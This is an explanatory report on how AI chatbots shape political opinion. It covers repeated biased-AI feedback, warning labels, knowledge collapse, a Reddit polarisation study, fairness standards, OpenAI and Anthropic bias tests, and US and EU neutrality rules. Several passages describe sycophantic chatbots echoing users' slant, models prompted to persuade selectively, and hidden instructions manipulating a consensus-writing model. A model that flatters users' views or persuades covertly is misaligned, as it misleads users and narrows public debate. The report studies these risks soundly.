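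Slanted answers could have larger effects in everyday life than in the laboratory, because people may use chatbots repeatedly. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. Political opinions are probably harder to shift than judgements about faces, but people may consult a chatbot for years. No experiment described here followed people through months of ordinary use.

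Trust in chatbots could also increase the effect. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey after the UK's 2024 election, 87 per cent of those who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate, and 62 per cent thought they were politically neutral. Americans who compared answers side by side in a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly saw a left-leaning slant, but in everyday use people usually see one answer at a time.

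Conversations also differ from leaflets because each reader helps shape what the chatbot writes. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who get the same rude chatbot but will have very different conversations with it. Random assignment therefore shows the effect of getting that chatbot, not of any particular thing it wrote. The same chatbot could also have a different average effect on the public than on paid volunteers, because the two groups may talk to it differently.

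### Do warnings help?

Experiments on warnings have produced conflicting results.

| Study | What the AI did | Effect of warning people |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued against the user's position in a chat | Opinions moved about half as far |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested slanted phrases as people wrote | No reduction, before or after writing |
| *Warning labels* | Took the user's side in a personal matter | Changed how people saw the AI, not its influence |

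The most encouraging result comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Its two experiments used GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 to try to change the minds of 3,208 Americans on subjects such as housing. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the position the model argued for. A short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade, and may present facts selectively, cut that movement by 48 per cent. The notice didn't measurably reduce trust in AI generally.

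The 8.4-point figure probably overstates how much the model persuaded people. The model nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who start with an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. This affects warned and unwarned people alike, so the comparison between them is still fair, although some warned participants may have reported less change because they didn't want to seem gullible.

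Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people about the writing assistants before and after they used them, "and nothing helped". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot that supported the user in a personal matter, and labels didn't reduce its influence either.

A likely explanation is that people can resist an argument when they recognise it as one. They can easily tell that a chatbot is arguing with them when it contradicts them, especially after a warning. When an assistant finishes their sentence or a chatbot agrees with them, there is no obvious argument to resist. If so, warnings will help most against open persuasion and least against subtler slant, which people are more likely to encounter. But the studies also differed in their subjects, models and wording, and nobody has tested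 the same warning in all three settings.

Warnings could also make people resist accurate information. A resident who distrusts everything a chatbot writes about Mill Street is protected from its slant, but might dismiss a true statement about the pharmacy. Orchinik and Rand tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results don't show whether warned users can still tell good information from bad.

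## Does public debate as a whole become more uniform or more divided?

Experiments on individuals can't show what happens to public debate, because people also influence one another. A resident who picks up an argument from a chatbot may repeat it at a council meeting, a reporter may include it in an article, and the article may become training data for a future model. Small changes could build up this way, or they could disappear among everything else people hear.

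Researchers and commentators disagree about where this leads.

| Account | Reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Many people rely on similar models | Fewer distinct arguments and opinions |
| Hardening | Models agree with their users | Existing camps move further apart |
| Moderation | Models give middling answers that experts would support | Fewer people hold extreme views |
| Small effects | Most people follow little politics and are hard to persuade | Opinion barely changes |

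*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, lists both convergence and hardening as dangers. The two can happen together. Suppose supporters and opponents of the Mill Street closure have four arguments each, and average support is 70 out of 100 among supporters and 40 among opponents. Then everyone asks a chatbot to back up what they already think. Each camp settles on the argument the chatbot words best, and average support moves to 80 and 30. The town now has two arguments instead of eight, and the gap between the camps has grown from 30 points to 50.

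### How cheap answers could shrink what people know

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated how convergence might happen. He uses "knowledge collapse" to mean that the information available to people narrows over time, along with their sense of what is worth looking for.

In his model, knowledge is a bell-shaped curve (a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has slightly thicker tails than the normal curve). Common ideas lie in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether and how to learn something. Those who do their own research, for example in an archive, draw a random point from the whole curve. Those who ask an AI pay less but draw only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than two fifths of the curve.

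Public knowledge is a second curve, which Peterson fits to the 100 most recent points however people found them. He measures its distance from the true curve as

H(p, q) = (1/√2) √∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. A public that knew the middle perfectly and nothing beyond the cut-off would have a distance of about 0.5.

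People earn more the closer their own point brings public knowledge to the truth. They can't know in advance how much a point will earn, so they judge each method by what it yielded in earlier rounds. A discount on AI answers can make them the better buy even when they add less. But each AI answer adds a point to the middle of public knowledge and pushes out an older one, which may have come from a tail, and the person who chose the AI answer doesn't bear that loss.

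Every ten rounds, a new generation treats the knowledge it inherits as the full range, so AI answers then cover the middle of a narrower range. The generations can also be successive uses of AI, as in Peterson's example of a user who reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited pages.

A chatbot's omissions can compound when writers rely on earlier articles. Suppose 10 in every 100 articles about street closures mention wheelchair access, and chatbots always leave it out. If half of each year's writers ask a chatbot and the other half interview residents, 5 in every 100 articles will mention it every year. If the second half read the previous year's articles instead, the figure will fall to 5 in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third.

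After nine generations in the simulation in Peterson's 2024 preprint, public knowledge is 0.09 from the truth if AI answers cost the same as research, 0.22 if they cost 20 per cent less and 0.40 if they cost half as much. His main result is that the 20 per cent discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount, which is consistent with these distances after rounding. For the 50 per cent discount he reports 3.2 times, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Either way, public beliefs end up further from the truth with the larger discount than with the smaller one.

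The result depends heavily on how much AI leaves out. If it omits only what lies more than two standard deviations from the average, roughly 5 per cent of the distribution, the effect is minimal. Without generational change, the tails become thinner but the damage doesn't grow, so there is no collapse. People can also stop the process themselves, because rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, and those who are quick to notice this start looking for it again.

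This last brake may be weaker in politics. Peterson compares the reward for rare knowledge to a patent, but nobody gets a similar reward for finding out what two disabled residents think. A reporter comes closest, since an overlooked complaint can make a good story. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related simulation by Collins and colleagues, in which people do better if they relearn something themselves after an answer copied from AI has failed. But people may never notice that a view of a street closure is one-sided, whereas they would notice a wrong answer about a bus timetable.

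Peterson also asked four models what philosophers say human well-being depends on. The answers became more varied when the request named a region, such as the Islamic world, but not when it added the word "diverse". Naming a region raised the score from 0.55 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means that every philosopher or tradition appears equally often. The models could produce less familiar names, but mainly for users who already knew which region to ask about. The models date from early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

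Other researchers have proposed different routes to the same outcome. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who learn for themselves also add to general knowledge, and AI gives them less reason to make the effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the outcome depends on how much effort people give up, which nobody measured for the model, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption is more plausible for local opinion, which people have to collect, than for many other subjects.

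Labelling AI-written text wouldn't necessarily break the loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article themselves. Detection software wouldn't flag the article, even though its ideas came from the model. Journalists who all read Google's top results cause the same problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

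### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Simulations show how debate could change, but not whether it has. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The comments date from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier.

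Software scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that each side favoured in Congress in 2021. Republicans, for instance, tend to prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". The researchers classed each author as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by their average score between June and 1 December 2021.

Compared with the previous year, liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after the release, and conservative-leaning authors' comments became 0.0026 more conservative. Wang and colleagues equate these shifts with moving a median comment on either side into the most extreme 30 per cent. Neutral authors hardly changed. Infrequent commenters shifted nearly four times as much as regulars, and their comments became longer and more predictable, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT.

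Replies that a detector attributed to ChatGPT tended to match the slant of whatever they answered, regardless of the replier's own leaning. This reinforced views when both people were on the same side and softened them when they weren't. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement outweighed the softening, and suspect that sycophancy was the cause. Overall, positions seemed to move apart, but comments became less hostile.

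### Did ChatGPT cause the change on Reddit?

Wang and colleagues use the change from autumn to winter in 2021–22 to estimate what would have happened in 2022–23 without ChatGPT. They also estimate how much the comments changed within each year. In the table, a plus sign means a move towards the conservative end.

| Authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
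| Liberal-leaning, seldom commented | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Conservative-leaning, seldom commented | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Comments by liberals and conservatives barely shifted when ChatGPT arrived. Almost all of the measured effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre.

That earlier movement may be a statistical artefact. Someone who wrote three comments and happened to use a Republican phrase in one of them would count as conservative-leaning. Their next comments would probably score closer to the average even if their opinions stayed the same, an effect called regression to the mean. The researchers classified commenters using a period that included autumn 2021 but not the following winter, so the comparison year could show convergence even if nobody had changed. The months around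 ChatGPT's release all came after that period, so they would show much less of this effect.

Regression to the mean would also explain why people who seldom commented showed the largest effect, since chance affects an average more when it is based on only a few comments. It would also explain why the effect began suddenly, because the classification period ended almost exactly a year before ChatGPT's release.

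Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the release date moved three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no sign that polarisation had already begun. But checking for an earlier rise doesn't address the possibility that people only seemed to converge during the comparison year. Classifying commenters by their comments from June to August 2021 would avoid the overlap and show how much of the effect remains.

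Several political events also took place around the time of the release. The US midterm elections were held on 8 November 2022, and Donald Trump announced a new presidential campaign a week later. On 19 December, a House committee referred Trump for prosecution, which Wang and colleagues think explains a brief move to the right in the comments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* also found a change after a political event. Americans' political conversations with chatbots became more opinionated, emotional and extreme after the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Trump, while conversations in other countries did not.

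The slant score has weaknesses. It attributes half of the comments to conservative-leaning users, although r/politics has a reputation for being left-wing. It counts phrases, so a liberal who mocks the term "death tax" may score as conservative. This also affects the finding that ChatGPT's replies echo the original post, because a chatbot that repeats the other person's words before disagreeing would seem to share their slant. The detector is another weak point, because the paper the researchers cite for it was published by OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

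The fall in hostility is probably real, but ChatGPT is an unlikely cause. Compared with the previous year, hostility fell about three times as much among regular commenters as among people who seldom commented, yet the regulars' writing showed the least sign of ChatGPT. The end of the midterm campaign is a simpler explanation. Less hostile comments don't prove that people dislike the other side less.

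Wang and colleagues word their main result more carefully in the abstract of an August 2026 revision. They write that people posted increasingly liberal or conservative comments, whereas the earlier version described the people themselves as becoming more liberal or conservative.

### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

Some commentators expect AI to reduce polarisation. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, compares chatbots with the few American television networks of the 1950s and 1960s, which gave most people much the same news. Cable television ended that, and the number of national cable networks rose from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998. Mihm thinks chatbots could restore some of the old consensus because they tend to give the most likely answer. He also warns that the networks marginalised dissenters and that chatbots favour conventional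 wisdom too.

The writer Dan Williams calls language models a "technocratising" force. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his argument that they "shift influence back towards expert opinion", whereas social media gave more influence to the public.

John Burn-Murdoch made a similar argument in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026, concluding that social media is polarising and that AI may be the opposite. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his data came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey.

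James Rosen-Birch describes Burn-Murdoch's method in a critique for UnHerd (2026). Language models played the part of users and discussed politics with the main chatbots. Half of these simulated users had opinions taken from survey data. Burn-Murdoch then calculated where each one ended up:

final opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

If this description is right, the analysis shows where chatbots' answers lie, but how far users move toward them is an assumption. If two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale and each moves a fifth of the way toward a chatbot's answer of 50, they end up at 18 and 82, and the gap between them shrinks from 80 to 64. If a sycophantic chatbot instead answers 0 to the first and 100 to the second, they end up at 8 and 92, and the gap grows to 84.

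Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 per cent weight has no basis in the *Science* persuasion study that Burn-Murdoch cited, in which researchers told the models to persuade people. He also argues that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Feroz and Kunst's experiment with rewritten headlines supports this, since their simulated readers changed their views more than real readers did.

There is better evidence on the chatbots' answers themselves. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and didn't favour any one party. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender. A model can reach the middle by siding with the left on some issues and the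 right on others, and the middle differs between countries. In American tests, models have mostly been closer to Democrats.

Chatbots adapt their answers to the user's politics, but apparently not by much. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), presents preliminary results from 160 people in five states. In the last four days before the US midterms, they let a browser extension send political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, both with and without memory of past conversations.

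Turning memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The emphasis changed, but the sources and tone did not differ substantially. Democrats and Republicans were therefore still reading very similar answers. This test wouldn't detect any extra agreement caused by users stating their opinions in the question.

None of this shows that people become more moderate. The chatbot conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' study left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, which isn't evidence that their views moderated or hardened.

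### The case for small effects

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI mostly to reinforce what people already read and do. They think most people will still follow little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found political content in only 3.9 per cent of 4.30 million conversations, even though it counted questions about welfare benefits and official forms as political. In July 2025, OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users and 18 billion messages a week. If 3.9 per cent of those messages were political, the average user would send about one political message a week. This estimate is rough because the conversations came from public collections and don't represent all users.

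Average effects on opinion also look small. In the *Nature* experiment, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points on a 100-point scale after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. If the 8 per cent of American adults who used chatbots for election information in October 2026 had all moved that far in the same direction, average opinion would have shifted by about 0.3 points.

Small effects can still matter if they last. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect in the *Nature* experiment remained a month later, and that the shift reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. People had probably thought much less about the measure than about Trump. Most know even less about a local dispute such as the Mill Street closure, so chatbots could have more influence there.

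People can also change which issues they care about without changing their opinions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) links the narrow range of models' answers to agenda-setting, the media's influence on which subjects people consider important. *AI and Democratic Publics* calls for research on how AI might change publics and the feedback loops they depend on.

Nyhan and colleagues expect some effects to be larger. They think AI will matter most by making political material cheaper to produce for groups with few resources, and by letting governments build their preferred narratives into models. The fake local news sites that ChatGPT cited before the midterms may be an example of cheap production, although nobody has established who ran them. Qwen's more favourable answers about China's government fit the concern about state influence.

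### Which findings conflict?

The clearest conflict is between Burn-Murdoch's analysis, which implies that chatbots bring political camps closer together, and the Reddit study, which suggests that ChatGPT pushed them apart. Neither settles the question, because Burn-Murdoch's analysis assumes how far people's views move and the Reddit study depends on an unusual comparison year.

The two studies also looked at different uses of AI, Burn-Murdoch at private conversations and Wang and colleagues at public comments. A resident might ask a chatbot about the closure and come away slightly less certain, then have it write a reply that agrees enthusiastically with a neighbour's post. Both studies could then be right about the same person, and the forum would look more divided than the people who use it.

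Small effects on people's opinions are also compatible with knowledge collapse, which concerns the information available to people. Support for closing Mill Street might stay at 70 per cent in a yearly survey of the town's residents while mentions of wheelchair access disappear from the articles, the chatbots' answers and finally the council's discussions.

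## What counts as fair treatment of political views, and who decides?

A chatbot that never mentions wheelchair access may have treated the Mill Street debate unfairly, depending on the standard of fairness. Companies, governments and researchers use several standards, and these often conflict.

### Five standards, one question

Suppose 67 per cent of residents support closing Mill Street to cars and 30 per cent oppose it because of the shops. The other 3 per cent would accept the closure only if disabled drivers could still reach the pharmacy. A resident asks a chatbot, which has 300 words to answer, whether the closure is a good idea. If it gave each view equal space, each would get 100 words. If it divided the space in proportion to support, supporters would get 201 words, opponents 90, and those who want access for disabled drivers 9.

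| Standard | Supporters | Opponents | People who want an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for the two main sides | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Equal space for all three positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Space in proportion to support | 201 | 90 | 9 |

Equal space is easy to check, but somebody first has to decide how many sides there are. If there are two, the exemption is left out, and if there are three, 3 per cent of residents get as much space as 67 per cent. The proportional rule gives the 3 per cent nine words, just enough for "Disabled residents say they could not reach the pharmacy." In a list of separate points, they may get nothing. Under the guarantee for groups described earlier, they could claim a point only if the list had at least 34 points.

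A third standard is to include every reasonable view, however few people hold it. This protects the exemption without admitting every eccentric theory. But somebody has to judge which views are reasonable, because the number of people who hold a view doesn't show whether it is.

A fourth is accuracy, even where it favours one side. Pollution on Mill Street broke the legal limit on 41 days last year. If opponents insist that the air is clean, giving both claims equal space makes a measurement look like a matter of opinion, which journalists call false balance. An accurate answer would support the supporters' claim on this point, but it would also include the fact that the forecast of a 20 per cent fall in sales comes from the traders' own survey. Accuracy can't determine how much lost trade cleaner air is worth.

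Finally, the chatbot could follow the user's stated values, concentrating on sales for a shopkeeper and on the pharmacy for a wheelchair user. This serves the 3 per cent well when they ask, but the other 97 per cent may never hear about the problem. The chatbot could also become sycophantic. A sensible limit is to let the user's values affect which consequences the answer discusses, but not what it says about those consequences.

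Metaxa and Engler argue that the trade-off between neutrality and accuracy has no objective solution. They also doubt that neutrality serves the public, because they consider misinformation more widespread on the right. Many conservatives would reject that premise and regard any standard based on it as slanted.

Andrew Hall and two co-authors largely avoid the argument over definitions by asking users. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they suggest that companies measure how slanted people find their models' answers and adjust the models accordingly. This could produce answers that more people trust, but as described earlier, readers are unlikely to notice a view that every answer leaves out.

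### What companies promise

AI companies mix these standards. According to Metaxa and Engler, Meta wants its models to explain both sides of a contentious issue, and Google has moved from restricting election answers to a "both sides" approach. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises to keep ChatGPT objective by default, "with the user in control". This combines accuracy with the user's values without specifying what happens when they conflict.

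Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should be accurate, present several perspectives where people lack factual or moral consensus, and describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. Anthropic has also trained its models to answer so that nobody could identify them as liberal or conservative. This aim could conflict with accuracy on a subject where the facts favour one side. Businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect other values, so two chatbots that run on the same model may follow different standards.

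### What OpenAI's test scores

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then scored each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
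- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero.

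OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If 3.9 per cent of answers are political, matching the share of political messages in the conversation logs described earlier, then fewer than about one political answer in 390 showed signs of bias. At 18 billion messages a week, a rate just under 0.01 per cent would still mean up to 1.8 million biased answers. The estimate relies on an OpenAI model applying OpenAI's own definition of bias.

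### What Anthropic's test scores

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair covers a topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether the model refused. The table shows the results Anthropic published in November 2025.

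| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

A model can score well on even-handedness by being equally one-sided in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated opposing requests alike 94 per cent of the time but acknowledged the other side in only 35 per cent of its answers. A one-sided answer may be what someone who requests a persuasive essay wants. But each user normally sees the answer to only one of the two opposing requests, so treating both alike doesn't give that user a balanced view.

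The comparison between companies is also imperfect because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably change the results, though Gemini came first without one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of the pairs of answers they both graded, compared with 85 per cent agreement among people in a similar test. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake. They also disagreed about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer, which sounded helpful and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked.

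Anthropic has continued to publish scores. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (September 2026) gives 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Much of the gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point. Scores this close to 100 leave little room for the test to detect further improvement. OpenAI's election page, updated in October 2026, refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

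### What the company tests leave out

OpenAI's bias test excludes web search, so it can't show whether ChatGPT chooses its sources fairly. Anthropic separately checked how often two models searched the web when asked about the US midterms (92 and 95 per cent of the time), but not which pages they chose. In autumn 2026, OpenAI began supplying American voters with information from the organisation Democracy Works and live results from AP. Both sources seem sensible choices, but the bias test would not have detected a poor one. Forum AI's outside test, which Bloomberg Law reported, did score source selection.

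The tests are also weak at detecting missing minority views. Anthropic's pairs are built around two opposing sides, so a chatbot could write equally good essays for and against the Mill Street closure, never mention the pharmacy, and still get full marks. OpenAI's grader can penalise an answer for omitting a legitimate viewpoint, but only if the grader generates that viewpoint itself. A better test would collect real residents' opinions and measure how well an answer covers them, as researchers already do for summaries.

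Anthropic acknowledges other limits. Its test examines one reply at a time, so it can't detect a slant that develops over a long conversation. It also gives every topic equal weight, however much people care about it.

### The US government's neutrality rules

On 23 July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for implementing it that December. Government Executive (2025) reported that models must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

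OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with its principles in new contracts and to give staff a way to report answers that break them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy published its own version, under the same title, in May 2026. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB's memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

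The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, then drafted a stronger contract clause. Suppliers would have had to prove compliance and accept government testing or risk losing the contract, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the standards were vague. It also argued that no language model can be perfectly accurate, because its answers depend on probabilities, and asked the GSA to require only "commercially reasonable" efforts.

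In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting to a revised draft of GSA's AI clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued its policy around 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking, and adopted some of the public's suggestions (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Later in October, the Pentagon issued guidance for its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

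These rules apply only to government purchases, but they could affect the public because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its neutrality test to the White House campaign against "woke AI". Political pressure may have influenced the timing, but it can't fully explain the work, since Anthropic began training models on these traits in early 2024 and reporting bias results in February 2025, both before the order.

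### How far European rules reach

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. They must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, and pay for independent audits. Google Search has been designated, so these duties cover its AI answers.

A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify. The act defines a platform as a service that publishes what its users post, and a search engine as one that searches websites. A chatbot that searches the web before answering resembles a search engine, but one that relies only on its training fits neither definition well. The same paragraph about Mill Street could therefore be audited when it appears above Google's links, but not when it appears in a chatbot that the Commission has not designated.

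The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Metaxa and Engler explain that, under its code of practice, developers of large models must reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, which could include political answers. Neither law prescribes how much space an answer should give each party.

### Should governments set the rules?

The main argument for public rules is that private companies already decide how chatbots treat political views, and voters can't remove their executives. Erikson wants governments to make companies adopt policies on voting advice and submit to independent audits. Few voters would read the audits, but journalists would report the results, as they did when the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots. Brazil's electoral court went further and banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson opposes going that far because chatbots can help people who know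 little about politics. Brazil's ban also seems to have been hard to enforce, since Ekō found that chatbots went on recommending candidates.

The main argument against letting governments decide what counts as fair is that they have a direct interest in what chatbots tell voters. An administration that bans "ideological dogmas" also decides what counts as one. 商傳媒 reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and for a time ordered agencies to stop using its technology. That dispute was about military use, which suggests that officials can easily use an accusation of bias for another purpose.

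The danger extends beyond one country or party. Erikson points out that the US government could influence foreign elections by giving orders to American chatbot companies. Metaxa and Engler, who call the 2025 order "misguided and harmful", mention a warning that future laws could stop chatbots from giving information about reproductive healthcare.

The risk depends partly on the kind of rule. Suppose a council that supports the Mill Street closure buys a chatbot for its website. If the council can cancel the contract over answers it considers ideological, the supplier has a reason to leave out complaints about the pharmacy. If the contract instead requires the supplier to publish its standard and let outsiders test the chatbot, the council has less power over the answers. A company could still openly choose a slant under such a rule, but residents could find out about it.

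### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that outsiders need to test models continuously because a single audit can soon be out of date. They sum up the reasons with the mnemonic DEEP: models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised. Answers vary by chance, often vanish and differ between users. Companies can also change a model or its instructions without notice, and nobody can find out what a chatbot would have answered last month. Models are embedded in products whose filters can change or block an answer, and a phone may run a smaller model than a website does.

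Metaxa and Engler's own system, AI Watchman, sends models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. It found signs that GPT-4.1 refused more questions about Israel in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. Like the change in GPT-5's answers on abortion, this could reflect a company decision, but these results alone can't prove it.

Cost is the most immediate obstacle. Asking five models about 300 topics, 20 times each, produces 30,000 answers. Doing this weekly produces 1.56 million a year, and adding a second language doubles the total. Metaxa and Engler want companies to offer researchers cheaper access, foundations to help fund shared systems, and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits. They don't think researchers can depend on companies for data, because social media companies repeatedly restricted access to theirs.

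Monitoring with standard questions and new accounts can record answers before they change or disappear, but it reveals less about embedded and personalised models. To study those, researchers need to test the finished products and recruit real users, as the Princeton team did with its browser extension. They should also keep some questions secret so that companies can't train their models to do well on them. Even a complete record would only show how the answers changed, and people would still disagree about whether the new ones were fairer.

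### Formal decisions and informal debate

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that models should stay out of formal democratic decisions but could improve the informal debate around them. Much of their case concerns whether the losing side has a clear reason to accept the result. After a majority vote it does, because anyone can recount the ballots. If a language model writes a consensus statement, nobody can inspect how it weighed people's views, and running the model again may produce a different text. Someone could also manipulate the model with hidden instructions.

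They are similarly wary of models that vote or negotiate on people's behalf. Even if a model predicted a citizen's opinions perfectly, that citizen would lose the chance to take part and to change their mind after facing an opponent. They also don't think politics has a shortage of proposals that a model could fill. A machine-written compromise may win support only because it is vague enough to hide the disagreement.

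Lazar and Manuali find summaries of public comments a harder case, because officials can't read everything. Human summarisers are biased too, but each reads a limited number of comments, so their biases may partly cancel out, and their employers can hold them to account. One model can repeat the same bias across every consultation. Lazar and Manuali still think models could do this job well once researchers work out what a good democratic summary requires.

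In informal debate, they expected models to help people find and understand information, translate or simplify official documents, and build feeds that discourage extremism. They did not consider the models of the time reliable enough, but thought developers could train and test them for these roles. A resident with poor English could then understand the Mill Street proposal, while councillors would still decide it by a vote.

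This division protects the vote, but informal use is not always safer for minority views. If a council publishes an AI summary of residents' comments, the disabled residents can compare it with what they wrote and object before the vote. They can't check thousands of private chatbot answers this way. If those answers all leave out the pharmacy, other residents may never learn of the problem, and councillors may face little pressure to solve it.
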